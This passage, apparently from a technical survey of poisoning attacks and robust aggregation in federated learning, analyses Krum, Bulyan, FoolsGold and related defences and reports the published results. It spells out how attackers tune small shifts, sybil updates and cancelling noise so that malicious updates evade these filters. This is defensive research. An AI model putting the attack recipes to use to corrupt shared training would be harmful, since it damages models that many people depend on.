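*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) presents an attack on filters that use Euclidean distance, which does not show how a difference is spread across coordinates. Every attacker sends the honest mean with an extra amount γ added to a single coordinate, and γ is as large as the filter will accept.

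An attacker whose update has almost no error in the other coordinates can put the whole honest spread, √d·σ, into one coordinate. With the most attackers Krum allows, n = 2f + 3, the limit on γ under the noise model is √f·√d·σ, which grows at the same rate as the estimate El Mhamdi and colleagues derive. In the running example, the limit of 1.53 is 153 standard deviations of that coordinate.

Their MNIST test had 27 attackers among 57 clients and a network of about 80,000 parameters, for which the limit would be about 1,470 standard deviations. The attack lasted 50 epochs, but under Krum the model was still ineffective 950 epochs later. On CIFAR-10, 18 attackers among 39 clients attacked throughout, and Krum's accuracy was down by 33% at epoch 1,000. With nine attackers among 39 clients on MNIST, Krum failed at an initial learning rate of 1 but withstood the attack at 0.2, although the model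 then learned very slowly.

### Bulyan's reply

Bulyan adds a check on each coordinate. The server

1. runs Krum, moves the selected update into a separate set, and repeats until the set holds n − 2f updates;
2. finds the median of each coordinate within that set;
3. averages the n − 4f values closest to each median.

Attackers supply at most f of the n − 2f updates in the set, which is a minority, so they can't make an extreme value the median. The values nearest the median therefore lie close to honest ones. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in every coordinate, the expected difference between Bulyan's output and any honest client's value is on the order of σ rather than √d·σ. In tests with nine attackers among 39 clients, the single-coordinate attack did not affect Bulyan on either dataset.

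Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so it tolerates only one attacker among ten clients and needs at least 15 clients to tolerate three. Its guarantee also leaves room for an attack, because if each of the d coordinates can be wrong by σ, the whole update can be wrong by √d·σ, which is as large as the spread of the honest updates.

### A small change in every coordinate

In the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the attackers compute the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of the honest updates in each coordinate j, and all of them send μⱼ + z·σⱼ. This is the "small shift" that reduced Krum and the median to 10% accuracy in the 2023 comparison by Li and colleagues.

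Baruch and colleagues choose z by considering the median. The attackers want the median to be at least as extreme as their own value, so a majority of clients must lie at that value or beyond it. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, a majority is 26, so two honest clients must happen to lie further out than the attackers. Two out of 50 is 4%, and a normal distribution has 4% of its values above 1.75 standard deviations, so z = 1.75. In general, the attackers need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest clients, and z is the largest value for which

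Φ(z) < (n − s)/n,

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

This formula gives a slightly too large z. The two extra values have to come from the 26 honest clients, and on average only one of their values lies beyond 1.75. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, uses a version that counts only honest clients, Φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f). It gives z = 1.43 in the same case and only 0.18 in the running example.

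### Why the shifted update looks central

Krum compares distances rather than medians, so it can accept a larger z. If σ is the same in every coordinate, the offset is z times the honest spread, and the expected squared distance from a shifted update to an honest one is (1 + z²)·dσ², compared with 2dσ² between two honest updates. When z is below 1, the shifted update is therefore closer, on average, to the honest updates than they are to each other.

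At z = 0.5 in the running example, this squared distance is 1.25. Each attacker has a Krum score of 3 × 1.25 = 3.75, because its two accomplices add nothing. An honest client's five nearest neighbours are the three attackers and two honest peers, so it scores 7.75. Even a lone attacker would win, with a lower score (6.25) than an honest client (9.25). Baruch and colleagues note that only one client has to send the malicious update to defeat Krum.

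An honest update is further from the mean than the attackers' update because chance makes some of its errors large. Among its 10,000 coordinates, about 3,200 lie more than one standard deviation from the mean and about 27 lie more than three. No coordinate of the attackers' update is more than half a standard deviation from the mean.

Filters that compare direction or length have the same problem. If the gradient has length 1 and the shift is at right angles to it, the shifted update has a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to an honest update, compared with 0.5 between two honest updates. The shifted update is also shorter, with a length of 1.12 compared with 1.41.

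However, all 10,000 small changes add up along a single direction, in which honest updates have a standard deviation of only 0.01. The malicious updates are 0.5 away in that direction, or 50 standard deviations. The server could easily detect the shift by measuring updates along that direction, but it doesn't know which direction to measure.

### Why a small bias does harm

In any one round, this shifted update is closer to the true gradient than a typical honest update is, but it does harm when repeated. Over T rounds, independent errors partly cancel and move the model by about √T honest spreads times the step size, while a constant shift of z spreads moves it by z·T in the same units. At z = 0.5, after 100 rounds, independent errors move the model by about 10 and the constant shift moves it by 50.

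The gradient grows as the model moves away from its best point, and this eventually stops the drift. If the server selects a shifted update every round, training settles where the gradient cancels the shift, which in the example happens at a gradient length of 0.5. On a quadratic error surface with curvature μ, the excess error at that point is z²dσ²/(2μ), and the model drifts further when μ is smaller.

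Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a filter cannot avoid this kind of error if it ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds. For any such filter, there is a problem on which the expected excess error after t rounds is still at least on the order of (f/n)·dσ²/μ, if there are at least 4(1 + log t) attackers. The theorem covers Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. It also covers rules with memory if different clients can be malicious in each round, because a client's history then reveals nothing. They also show that momentum, which averages each client's updates over time, can expose the shift if the attackers are the same clients in every round.

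The harm builds up only if the bias keeps the same direction from round to round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured how often the coordinates of malicious updates changed sign between rounds in two other attacks on MNIST. In one, about 10% of coordinates changed sign each round for nearly 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The rate later rose above 40%, and the model recovered. The shift in *A Little Is Enough* always has the same sign, so shifts from different rounds don't cancel out.

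According to *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), when all clients have the same data distribution, attackers can do harm only by exploiting noise in the honest clients' gradients. If those gradients were exact, σ would be zero and so would the shift.

The attack is relevant in practice because the real gradients measured in 2019 were too noisy for a guarantee like Krum's (2017) to apply. A reviewer quoted in *A Little Is Enough* (NeurIPS 2019) asked whether it was a tautology to show that defences fail outside their own assumptions. The theory supports this objection, since where Krum's guarantee does apply in the running example, a shift of 1.5 spreads is at most 17% of the gradient.

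### The 2019 results

Baruch and colleagues used 51 clients with IID data. Without an attack, their networks reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. They first applied the shift to every client, to see how much damage it could do. At z = 0.5, accuracy fell to 89.0% on MNIST and 28.4% on CIFAR-10. At z = 1, it fell to 82.4% and 20.9%.

On CIFAR-10, 20% of the clients attacked with z = 1. In a separate test, 12 attackers planted a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image. They trained a backdoored model with a penalty for distance from the honest mean, then clipped every parameter to within 0.2 standard deviations of that mean. The table shows percentages for CIFAR-10. The first column is calculated from the relative losses in the paper.

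| Rule | Accuracy under the untargeted attack | Accuracy with the backdoor | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | 43 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 33 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Bulyan | 29 | 51.9 | 84.3 |
| Krum | 20 | 52.5 | 95.1 |

Krum's 20% accuracy is almost what the model had when every client sent a shifted update, which suggests that Krum selected an attacker in nearly every round. Even with 5% of clients malicious, Krum's accuracy fell by a third. Plain averaging did best because the honest clients diluted the shift. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean, probably because its first stage can concentrate the attackers. If Krum puts all 12 attackers into that stage's set of 27, their share rises from 24% to 44%.

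On MNIST, with 12 attackers and z = 1.5, Krum was again the worst rule. The noise model does not predict this, since it puts Krum's limit at 1.36 in this setting. Either the real noise differed from the model or the implementation differed from the original rule. For example, summing distances instead of squared distances would raise the limit to about 1.75.

None of these experiments tested the paper's formula for z. For 12 attackers among 51 clients, the formula gives only 0.6, or 0.36 when it counts only honest clients. The published version, *A little is enough* (2019), adds CIFAR-100 and reports that fewer than 25% of clients can reduce accuracy by 50%.

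### Min-Max and Min-Sum

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced the formula for z with a direct search. The attackers send A = V̄ + γ·p, where V̄ is the mean of the honest updates and p is a harmful direction, such as the reverse of that mean. They then look for the largest γ that satisfies one of two constraints, in which i and j are honest clients:

Min-Max: maxᵢ ‖A − Vᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖

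Min-Sum: Σᵢ ‖A − Vᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖².

The Min-Max attack keeps the malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A distance threshold strict enough to catch it would therefore also catch an honest pair. The Min-Sum attack keeps the malicious update's total squared distance from the honest updates no larger than that of the most outlying honest client. A filter that removes clients in order of this total, largest first, would remove at least one honest client before it reached the attackers.

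Under the noise model with seven honest clients, Min-Max allows an offset of about 1.07 honest spreads, and Min-Sum allows about 0.93. Krum would select three identical updates at either offset.

Neither Min-Max nor Min-Sum guarantees that Krum will accept the malicious update, because both set their limits from the most extreme honest updates, while Krum keeps the most central one. Suppose one of the seven honest clients has unusual data that puts its mean 3 units from the others, and the attackers shift their update at right angles to that difference. Min-Max then allows an offset of 1.9 and Min-Sum allows 2.7, both too far for Krum to accept. Min-Sum is the looser constraint here, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it as the stricter one.

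Malicious clients made up 20% of all clients in the tests. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the AlexNet network lost on CIFAR-10. The first number in each pair is for attackers who knew the honest updates, and the second is for attackers who had only their own clients' data.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
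| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 / 18.1 | 17.4 / 13.7 | 30.1 / 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 20.5 / 19.7 | 27.8 / 31.7 | 30.8 / 30.4 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 33.8 / 30.0 | 35.5 / 40.6 | 44.5 / 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 22.8 / 19.4 | 41.6 / 38.7 | 33.5 / 27.9 |

Results on other data varied widely. On FEMNIST, a non-IID collection of handwriting from 3,400 people, Min-Max lowered Multi-Krum's accuracy by 79.5 points but Krum's by only 0.1 when the attacker knew the honest updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that when honest clients differ greatly, the attack places its updates so far out that Krum easily discards them, as in the example with one outlier.

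On Purchase, a dataset with 100 classes, the *A Little Is Enough* attack raised Krum's accuracy from 62.1% to 77.9%. The researchers attribute this to a regularising effect of small noise. I think a simpler explanation is that the malicious update, a slightly shifted honest mean, contains less error than the single honest update Krum would otherwise use. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates, reached 91.9% on the same data without an attack.

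Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a filter, DnC, which finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the clients furthest along it. This can detect a shift that doesn't show up in total distance, but only if the shift stands out from the noise in the honest updates. In the running example, that requires a z above about 0.6.

### How much the attackers need to know

All these attacks start from the honest mean, which the attacker can estimate without intercepting other clients' updates if the data is IID. Each malicious client can compute an honest update from its own data before sending a false one, and Baruch and colleagues estimate the mean and standard deviations from those updates alone. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that their attacker may need only its own estimate of the gradient.

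An estimate from three clients is off by about 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 honest spreads. This error uses up part of the distance Krum allows and lowers the largest possible z in the running example from 1.53 to 1.41. The error largely cancels because it changes from round to round, while the shift remains. This fits the CIFAR-10 table, where knowing the honest updates made little consistent difference. Less informed attackers sometimes did more damage, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to random variation between runs.

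With non-IID data, the attackers' own clients are a less reliable sample. On FEMNIST, when attackers could not see the honest updates, the damage to Bulyan fell from 32.0 to 20.5 points for *A Little Is Enough* and from 40.0 to 30.4 points for Min-Sum. But Min-Max did 79.5 points of damage to Multi-Krum in both cases.

PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, uses fake clients with no genuine data. The attacker chooses a random sign for each parameter at the start, and the fake clients push each parameter in its chosen direction in every round. They estimate the size of honest updates from changes in the global model, and make their own updates smaller if a statistical test shows that the model isn't moving as intended. In experiments on five datasets, the attack broke eight defences and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing.

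Placing malicious updates inside the honest spread still requires control of many clients. In the sign-change measurements, there was one fake client for every five genuine ones. Attackers also have to take part often enough for the bias to build up. When the server in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments picked only ten of the 50 clients each round, the attacks generally did less damage, because many rounds included few attackers. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) describes the impact of poisoning on production systems as not fully understood.

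### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences, using a small network on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average accuracy (%) across defences when clients sent one gradient per round.

| Data | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, IID | 96.9 | 88.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 | 58.0 |
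| MNIST, non-IID | 93.7 | 31.6 | 27.6 | 26.0 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 74.7 | 74.4 | 67.1 | 66.8 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 63.0 | 57.7 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 42.8 |

On IID data, the three attacks that stay close to honest updates had fairly little effect. *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.3 points, according to the benchmark because the formula produces a small z. With ten attackers among 50 clients, for example, the formula gives z = 0.25, while Baruch and colleagues used z = 1 on the same dataset.

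On non-IID MNIST, the same three were the most damaging of the eight model-poisoning attacks. The wider spread of honest updates lets attackers shift their own updates further without standing out. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the three attacks caused drops of 5 to 13 points.

The results also depended on the training method. When clients took several local steps per round, *A Little Is Enough* reduced average accuracy on IID MNIST to 53.1%, while Min-Max and Min-Sum left it at about 91%. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy stayed above 71% under all three attacks.

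Gaussian noise did the most damage in three of the table's four rows, although Krum easily rejects large noise. The averages include, for example, defences that shorten long updates but never reject distant ones.

Across all eight model-poisoning attacks on IID MNIST, with one gradient per round, Krum averaged 70.4% accuracy and Bulyan 69.8%, slightly below plain averaging at 71.2%, while DnC averaged 95.1%. On non-IID MNIST, Krum and Bulyan fell to about 45% and DnC to 66.1%. FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server computes from its own clean data, averaged 88.3% on the same non-IID data.

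## FoolsGold: when attackers are more alike than honest clients

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar to one another. Fung and colleagues designed it to stop targeted attacks by sybils, which are clients that one attacker controls and trains towards the same chosen error. It works best on non-IID data, where honest updates can differ from one another more than malicious ones do.

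### Why sybils are alike without copying each other

Suppose two sybils hold images of handwritten 1s labelled as 7s. They draw different random batches, so their updates are not identical, but both push the model towards reading a 1 as a 7. Each update is therefore a shared vector m plus independent noise. The sybils don't need to communicate. In the scenario *XFED* describes, malware gives every infected client the same aim, and each client works alone.

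Honest clients that hold different data don't share such a vector. For example, a client with only 3s pushes the model towards answering 3, while one with only 8s pushes it towards 8.

A single round may not be enough to tell sybils from honest clients. In the running example, if m has length 1, two sybils have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, and so do two honest clients with IID data and a gradient of length 1. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) add in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that small batches make the problem worse.

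FoolsGold can therefore compare the sum of each client's updates over all rounds so far. After T rounds, the shared part of a sybil's sum has length T‖m‖, while the noise has grown only to about √T·√d·σ. The similarity of two sybils' sums is then about

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + dσ²/T),

which is 0.91 after 10 rounds and 0.99 after 100.

With IID data, the summed updates of honest clients also look alike at first, but they become easier to separate from the sybils' as training continues. Honest gradients shrink as the model learns, while the sybils' gradient stays large as long as the server blocks their attack. Suppose the honest gradients add up to a vector of length 10, most of it from the first ten rounds. The similarity of two honest sums is then about 0.9 after 10 rounds, 0.5 after 100 and 0.03 after 3,000.

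The server can build these sums only if clients keep the same identity. Sybils that leave and rejoin under new names lose their history.

### Multi-Krum with one digit per client

Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding the images of one digit. The clients trained a one-layer classifier for 3,000 rounds with batches of 50. Up to nine sybils joined them, all holding the same mislabelled 1s. The table shows the paper's percentages for plain averaging.

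| Sybils | Accuracy on other digits | Accuracy on 1s | 1s read as 7s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 89.4 | 60.7 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 88.8 | 0.0 | 96.2 |

Two sybils were enough to defeat ten honest clients because only one of the ten had any 1s. The other nine had no examples that contradicted the false labels. Even when most clients are honest, attackers can outnumber the honest clients that have examples of the class under attack.

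Multi-Krum did especially badly here, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of sybils as an input. It removed honest clients because their updates varied more than the sybils' did. The median and the trimmed mean also failed as the number of sybils grew.

A simplified calculation of the Krum scores shows how this happens. Suppose any two updates trained on different data are a squared distance D apart, and the distances between sybils are negligible. With ten honest clients and f sybils, each score is the sum of the squared distances to the eight nearest neighbours. An honest client scores 8D. A sybil has f − 1 other sybils among its neighbours, so it scores only (9 − f)·D, which is 4D with five sybils.

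Multi-Krum then discards the five updates with the highest scores, all of them honest, and averages the five sybils' updates with those of the five remaining honest clients. If it discards honest clients at random, it has an even chance of discarding the only one with correctly labelled 1s. Krum's requirement that 2f + 2 < n holds throughout, since 12 is less than 15.

The problem also occurs with less extreme splits of the data. *CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li) tested Multi-Krum on MNIST with 100 clients, 10% of which flipped labels. The attack succeeded on 38% of the targeted images with non-IID data and on 14% with IID data.

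### How FoolsGold sets each client's weight

In each round, the server

1. adds each client's new update to the sum of its earlier ones;
2. computes the cosine similarity between every pair of sums, giving more importance to parameters with large values in the model's output layer;
3. finds vᵢ, the highest similarity between client i and any other client;
4. multiplies client i's similarity to client j by vᵢ/vⱼ if vⱼ is larger than vᵢ, a step called pardoning;
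5. gives client i a weight αᵢ of 1 minus its highest similarity after pardoning;
6. divides all the weights by the largest one;
7. replaces each weight with κ·(ln[αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)] + 0.5), where κ is a setting, and clips the result to between 0 and 1;
8. multiplies each update by its client's weight and adds the results to the model.

Fung and colleagues chose cosine similarity because a sybil can easily change the length of its update, but changing the direction weakens the attack. They use the highest similarity, not the average, so that one close match is enough to expose a sybil, however many other clients there are.

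Step 7 uses the logit function, which pushes weights towards 0 or 1. With κ = 1, a weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and a weight above about 0.62 becomes 1. Without this step, large numbers of sybils could together influence the model even if each had a tiny weight. If 990 sybils each kept a weight of 0.01, their total would be 9.9, almost as much as ten honest clients with full weight.

Suppose an honest client holds only 7s, and two sybils, A and B, train on 1s labelled as 7s. The sybils' updates have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The honest client's updates have a similarity of 0.6 to A's and 0.5 to B's, because they also push the model towards answering 7.

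| | Honest client | Sybil A | Sybil B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest similarity | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After pardoning | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 minus similarity | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| After rescaling | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Final weight (κ = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity to A from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4, because A is even more similar to another client. A and B have equal highest similarities, so pardoning doesn't change the similarity between them.

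With only three clients, rescaling would give the honest client full weight even without pardoning. Pardoning matters once a fourth client joins whose updates resemble nobody else's. The fourth client already has a weight of 1, so rescaling no longer helps the client with 7s, which gets a weight of 0.91 with pardoning but only 0.09 without it.

### Results against groups of sybils

In their main tests, Fung and colleagues set κ to 1 and switched off the history and the feature weighting, so those results mostly reflect similarity within a single round. They used MNIST, photographs of faces, records of network traffic and product reviews.

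FoolsGold stopped most of the attacks while keeping accuracy high. In the largest test, 990 sybils attacked ten honest clients on MNIST and failed. The same attack succeeded when the researchers removed the logit step. Larger groups of sybils are easier to detect because each sybil's update has more chances to closely match another's.

Fung and colleagues also varied how much the clients' data overlapped, from one class per client to the same mix of classes for everyone. They varied this separately for honest clients and for five sybils, in steps of 25%, which gave 25 combinations for each dataset. The sybils relabelled one class as another. When their data was fully mixed, only 10% of it was mislabelled.

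The FoolsGold paper reports a maximum attack rate below 1% on both MNIST and the face data, although one of its printed results for faces is 1.2%. It explains the success on IID data by the randomness of training, which keeps honest updates apart, while the false labels make the sybils' updates more alike. This explanation fits the noise model late in training, when honest gradients are short but the mislabelled examples still produce long ones.

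Fung and colleagues tried every pair of true and false digits on MNIST and found a maximum attack rate of 2%. Sybils that mixed honest examples into their data reached at most 0.3%. FoolsGold's weakest result was an attack rate of 4.76% on product reviews, where every client used a single example per update, which made the updates very noisy. In a similar test on MNIST, with single examples and 80% false labels, the attack succeeded until the researchers turned on FoolsGold's history.

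The filter also penalised some honest clients. When one attacker tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model answer 7, the attack failed completely, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model no longer recognised genuine 7s.

The three-client example suggests why. Without sybil B, the honest client and sybil A are each other's closest match, with a similarity of 0.6, so pardoning has no effect. If the other clients resemble nobody, both get a weight of 0.09, and the server largely blocks the honest client along with the attacker.

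### Lone attackers

FoolsGold performed worst against a single attacker, which has no other attackers to resemble. With IID data, a lone attacker could take over the model. Suppose ten honest clients have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and the attacker has a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. Pardoning reduces the attacker's similarity to 0.28, so its weight before rescaling is 0.72, while each honest client's is 0.1. Rescaling and the logit step then raise the attacker's weight to 1 and reduce every honest client's to 0.

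Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker. They tested the combination against five sybils together with a lone attacker that tried to replace the whole model with its own. Neither filter could stop both attacks alone, but in combination Multi-Krum removed the lone attacker and FoolsGold stopped the sybils.

Awan and colleagues report results for a similar combination. Their filter, CONTRA, also penalises clients whose updates are similar. With CONTRA alone, the attack success rate was 1.9% with 20 malicious clients and 8.4% with one. Adding Multi-Krum reduced the rate for one attacker to 2.7% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 84.9%.

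When combined with FoolsGold, Multi-Krum discards one update every round even if there is no lone attacker, and with non-IID data that update will often come from an honest client.

### Noise that cancels out

Sybils can also make themselves look different without weakening their attack. If two of them want to send a₁ and a₂, they can send a₁ + ζ and a₂ − ζ instead, where ζ is any vector they agree on. If the server gives both updates the same weight, the perturbations cancel and the model receives the full attack. Suppose a₁ and a₂ are the same vector of length 1 and ζ is at right angles to it. A ζ of length 1 reduces the similarity of the two updates from 1 to 0, and a ζ of length 2 reduces it to −0.6.

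Feature weighting is meant to stop attackers from hiding their similarity by perturbing their updates. Perturbations weaken the attack least when they are made to parameters that matter to neither the model nor the attack, such as those for the black background of MNIST images. A filter that ignores these parameters can still detect the similarity that comes from the attackers' shared aim.

Fung and colleagues found that the attack succeeded when the filter compared all parameters equally. When the filter compared only the most important parameters, and fewer than 10% of the total, the attack rate was close to zero. At 1%, accuracy began to fall because honest clients also looked alike on so few parameters. Weighting every parameter by its size worked about as well as the best cutoff, so the server does not have to find that cutoff.

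Siriwardhana, Porambage and colleagues tested a stronger version of the attack on MNIST in *Robust and Resilient Federated Learning for Securing Future Networks*. They used 40 clients with IID data, between 4 and 20 of them malicious. The attackers relabelled 1s as 7s and worked in groups of four. Each group created two noise vectors at right angles, N₁ and N₂, and each member used one of N₁, N₂, −N₁ and −N₂. The noise replaced 10% of the values in each malicious update, in parameters of little importance.

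With 12 attackers and no noise, FoolsGold protected the model. When the noise was 80 times the average size of the values in each update, the attack succeeded in 65% of runs. At 95 times or more, it succeeded in every run, and accuracy on 1s fell to zero. Larger groups of attackers needed less noise.

Siriwardhana and colleagues do not say whether they used feature weighting, which should discount exactly the parameters they filled with noise. They argue that the server would need data to learn which features matter, but Fung and colleagues' version needs no data because it measures importance from the model's output layer. A stronger objection to feature weighting is that attackers could put noise in important parameters too, though this would weaken the attack somewhat.

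Their own solution uses the size of the noise. The server splits the clients into two groups by the average size of the values in their updates. If the ratio between the groups' averages is above a threshold, it drops the group with the larger values. Otherwise it uses FoolsGold. With thresholds up to 1.5, this stopped the attack in every run at all noise levels from 80 to 120, and accuracy on 1s stayed between about 93% and 96%. At a threshold of 2.3, it failed in at least 80% of runs.

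Attackers must therefore add enough noise to mislead FoolsGold, but not so much that their updates become unusually large. A very low threshold slows training. Against label flipping without noise, training took an average of 68 rounds with plain FoolsGold and 107 with a threshold of 1.1.

### Sybils that wait

If the attacker knows that FoolsGold compares histories, its sybils can calculate how similar they are to each other before each round. They send poisoned updates only when this similarity is below a limit M, and otherwise send noise that makes them look less alike.

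Fung and colleagues tested this on MNIST with two sybils and feature weighting on. FoolsGold detected the attack when M was above 0.27. Below that, the sybils could escape detection but attacked in fewer rounds. If sybils send poison in a quarter of rounds, the attacker needs four of them to match one honest client's influence.

According to Fung and colleagues, the attacker needs at least ten sybils for each honest client that opposes the attack when M = 0.01. The attacker therefore needs many sybils if many honest clients hold the attacked class. But in the test with one digit per client, only one honest client has any 1s, so about ten sybils could be enough.

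Fung and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough sybils can defeat FoolsGold this way. They argue that the attacker doesn't know how many clients oppose it, so it is hard to choose M. They also suggest comparing random parts of the updates or of the history so that sybils can't predict the result, but they did not test this.

### When honest clients are also alike

The original tests used 10 to 50 honest clients, and in most of them each client held a different class. Awan and colleagues repeated the MNIST attack with 10 honest clients and 5 malicious ones. The attack rate was zero when each client held one digit, as in the original tests, but 6.7% when the data was IID.

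The next experiment used 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and varied the mix of digits and the share of attackers. FoolsGold still protected the targeted digit, limiting the attack to an average success rate of 2.7%. But overall accuracy averaged only 77.4%, about the same as plain averaging under attack (76.8%) and well below plain averaging without an attack (90%).

Awan and colleagues attribute this loss to FoolsGold penalising honest clients because they held similar data. The number of clients probably contributed, since with 100 clients and only ten digits, many hold similar data. FoolsGold reduces a client's weight after a single close match.

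CONTRA averages each client's several highest similarities instead of taking only the highest. It also keeps a reputation score that makes suspicious clients less likely to take part in later rounds. Across the same MNIST settings, CONTRA had an average accuracy of 82.2% and an average attack success rate of 0.9%. When a third of the clients were malicious and attempted a backdoor on MNIST, the attack succeeded 18% of the time under FoolsGold and 2.9% under CONTRA.

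### Where Krum and FoolsGold fail in opposite cases

High similarity indicates collusion only when sybils are more alike than honest clients. An attacker who controls the sybils' updates can make them more or less alike than the honest ones. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested Krum and FoolsGold against several such strategies in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. Ten simulated hospitals trained a model with 4,225 parameters to predict which patients would die in hospital, and sybils joined from round 10.

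The table shows results with ten sybils, except where noted. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 for random ranking. In the first four rows, each sybil adds its own noise to a shared random vector, and the amount of noise determines how similar their updates are.

| What the sybils send | Similarity between sybils | Krum | FoolsGold |
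| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical random vectors | 1 | below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| Noise at 0.1 times the vector's scale | 0.99 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Noise at 0.3 times the vector's scale | 0.92 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
| Noise at the same scale as the vector | 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.464 (five sybils) |
| Updates trained on reversed labels | not given | 0.113 | 0.892 |

Krum selected the identical vectors, just as it can select identical reversed updates. FoolsGold gave them no weight from the first round of the attack, and it still gave them none when sybils made up 60% of all clients. Krum's proof covers fewer than ten sybils among 20 clients. With only five sybils, Krum also withstood the reversed labels, scoring 0.889.

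Adding noise of the same scale as the vector reversed the outcome. The sybils' updates became less alike than the hospitals' updates, which all reflected similar medical patterns, so FoolsGold penalised the hospitals. The five sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third at round 10 to all of it by round 26. Tertulino and colleagues did not use feature weighting, but it might not have helped, since this noise affects every parameter.

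Both filters succeeded at the two intermediate noise levels because FoolsGold measures the angle between updates, while Krum measures the distance. Noise at 0.1 times the vector's scale barely changes the angle between two sybils, so FoolsGold still detects them. But across 4,225 parameters, the same noise separates them by a squared distance of about 85, which was enough for Krum to select an honest update instead. Combining the filters would not make this noise level safe for every server, since the same sybils defeated the coordinate-wise median.

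Comparing update histories exposes noisy sybils only if their noise averages out while their shared aim remains. If each update contains equal amounts of noise and shared aim, and the noise is fresh each round, the similarity between two sybils' histories rises from 0.5 to 0.91 after ten rounds. Sybils can keep it at 0.5 if each reuses its own noise every round.

Tertulino and colleagues recommend checking each hospital's identity before accepting its updates, which works regardless of what the sybils send. In their tests, it rejected every sybil. It could not stop genuine hospitals from reversing their own labels, so they combined it with the coordinate-wise median, which kept the score at about 0.893 when one or two hospitals did this.

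In the 2018 version, Fung and colleagues also suggest requiring a minimum similarity, so that the server would reject updates that are too different as well as those that are too alike. *ProDiGy*, covered in the next section, uses both signals in one score.

FoolsGold can also penalize an honest client whose update an attacker copies. Zhang and colleagues describe a "mimic" attack, in which malicious clients copy one honest client's update to give that client more influence. Under FoolsGold, the client would instead lose influence. The copy and the original would have a similarity of 1, so both would lose all their weight if the other clients were less alike. If each client held examples of only one digit, an attacker who copied the client with 1s could stop the model from learning 1s without using any false labels.

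## Clients with different data: mixing, momentum and the ProDiGy rule

With sampling noise alone, the expected squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ². Non-IID data adds 2ζ² to this, so a malicious update can differ more from the honest ones without standing out.

Researchers have proposed three ways to reduce this distance before the server filters the updates. Momentum averages each client's updates over time, bucketing averages the updates within random groups of clients, and nearest-neighbour mixing averages each update with those closest to it.

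### Client momentum

With momentum, client i doesn't send its latest gradient Vᵢ,ₜ in round t. It sends a running average,

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β)·Vᵢ,ₜ + β·mᵢ,ₜ₋₁

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old gradients fade. Karimireddy and colleagues describe this as averaging over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, which is ten when β = 0.9.

Noise from different rounds is independent, so much of it cancels. After many rounds, its expected squared length falls to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of the original, or 5.3% at β = 0.9. In the running example, the honest spread falls from 1 to 0.23, and the largest offset at which Krum selects three identical malicious updates falls in proportion, from 1.53 to 0.35. A small shift that attackers repeat every round doesn't cancel, so it becomes easier to detect.

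For IID data, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with momentum brings the gradient to zero as the number of rounds grows, which no filter without memory can guarantee. The proof requires the server's rule to have an expected squared error of at most c·(f/n)·ρ², where c is a constant and ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between honest updates. It also assumes that every client takes part in every round and that the same clients are malicious throughout. A phone that trains only occasionally would have few recent gradients to average.

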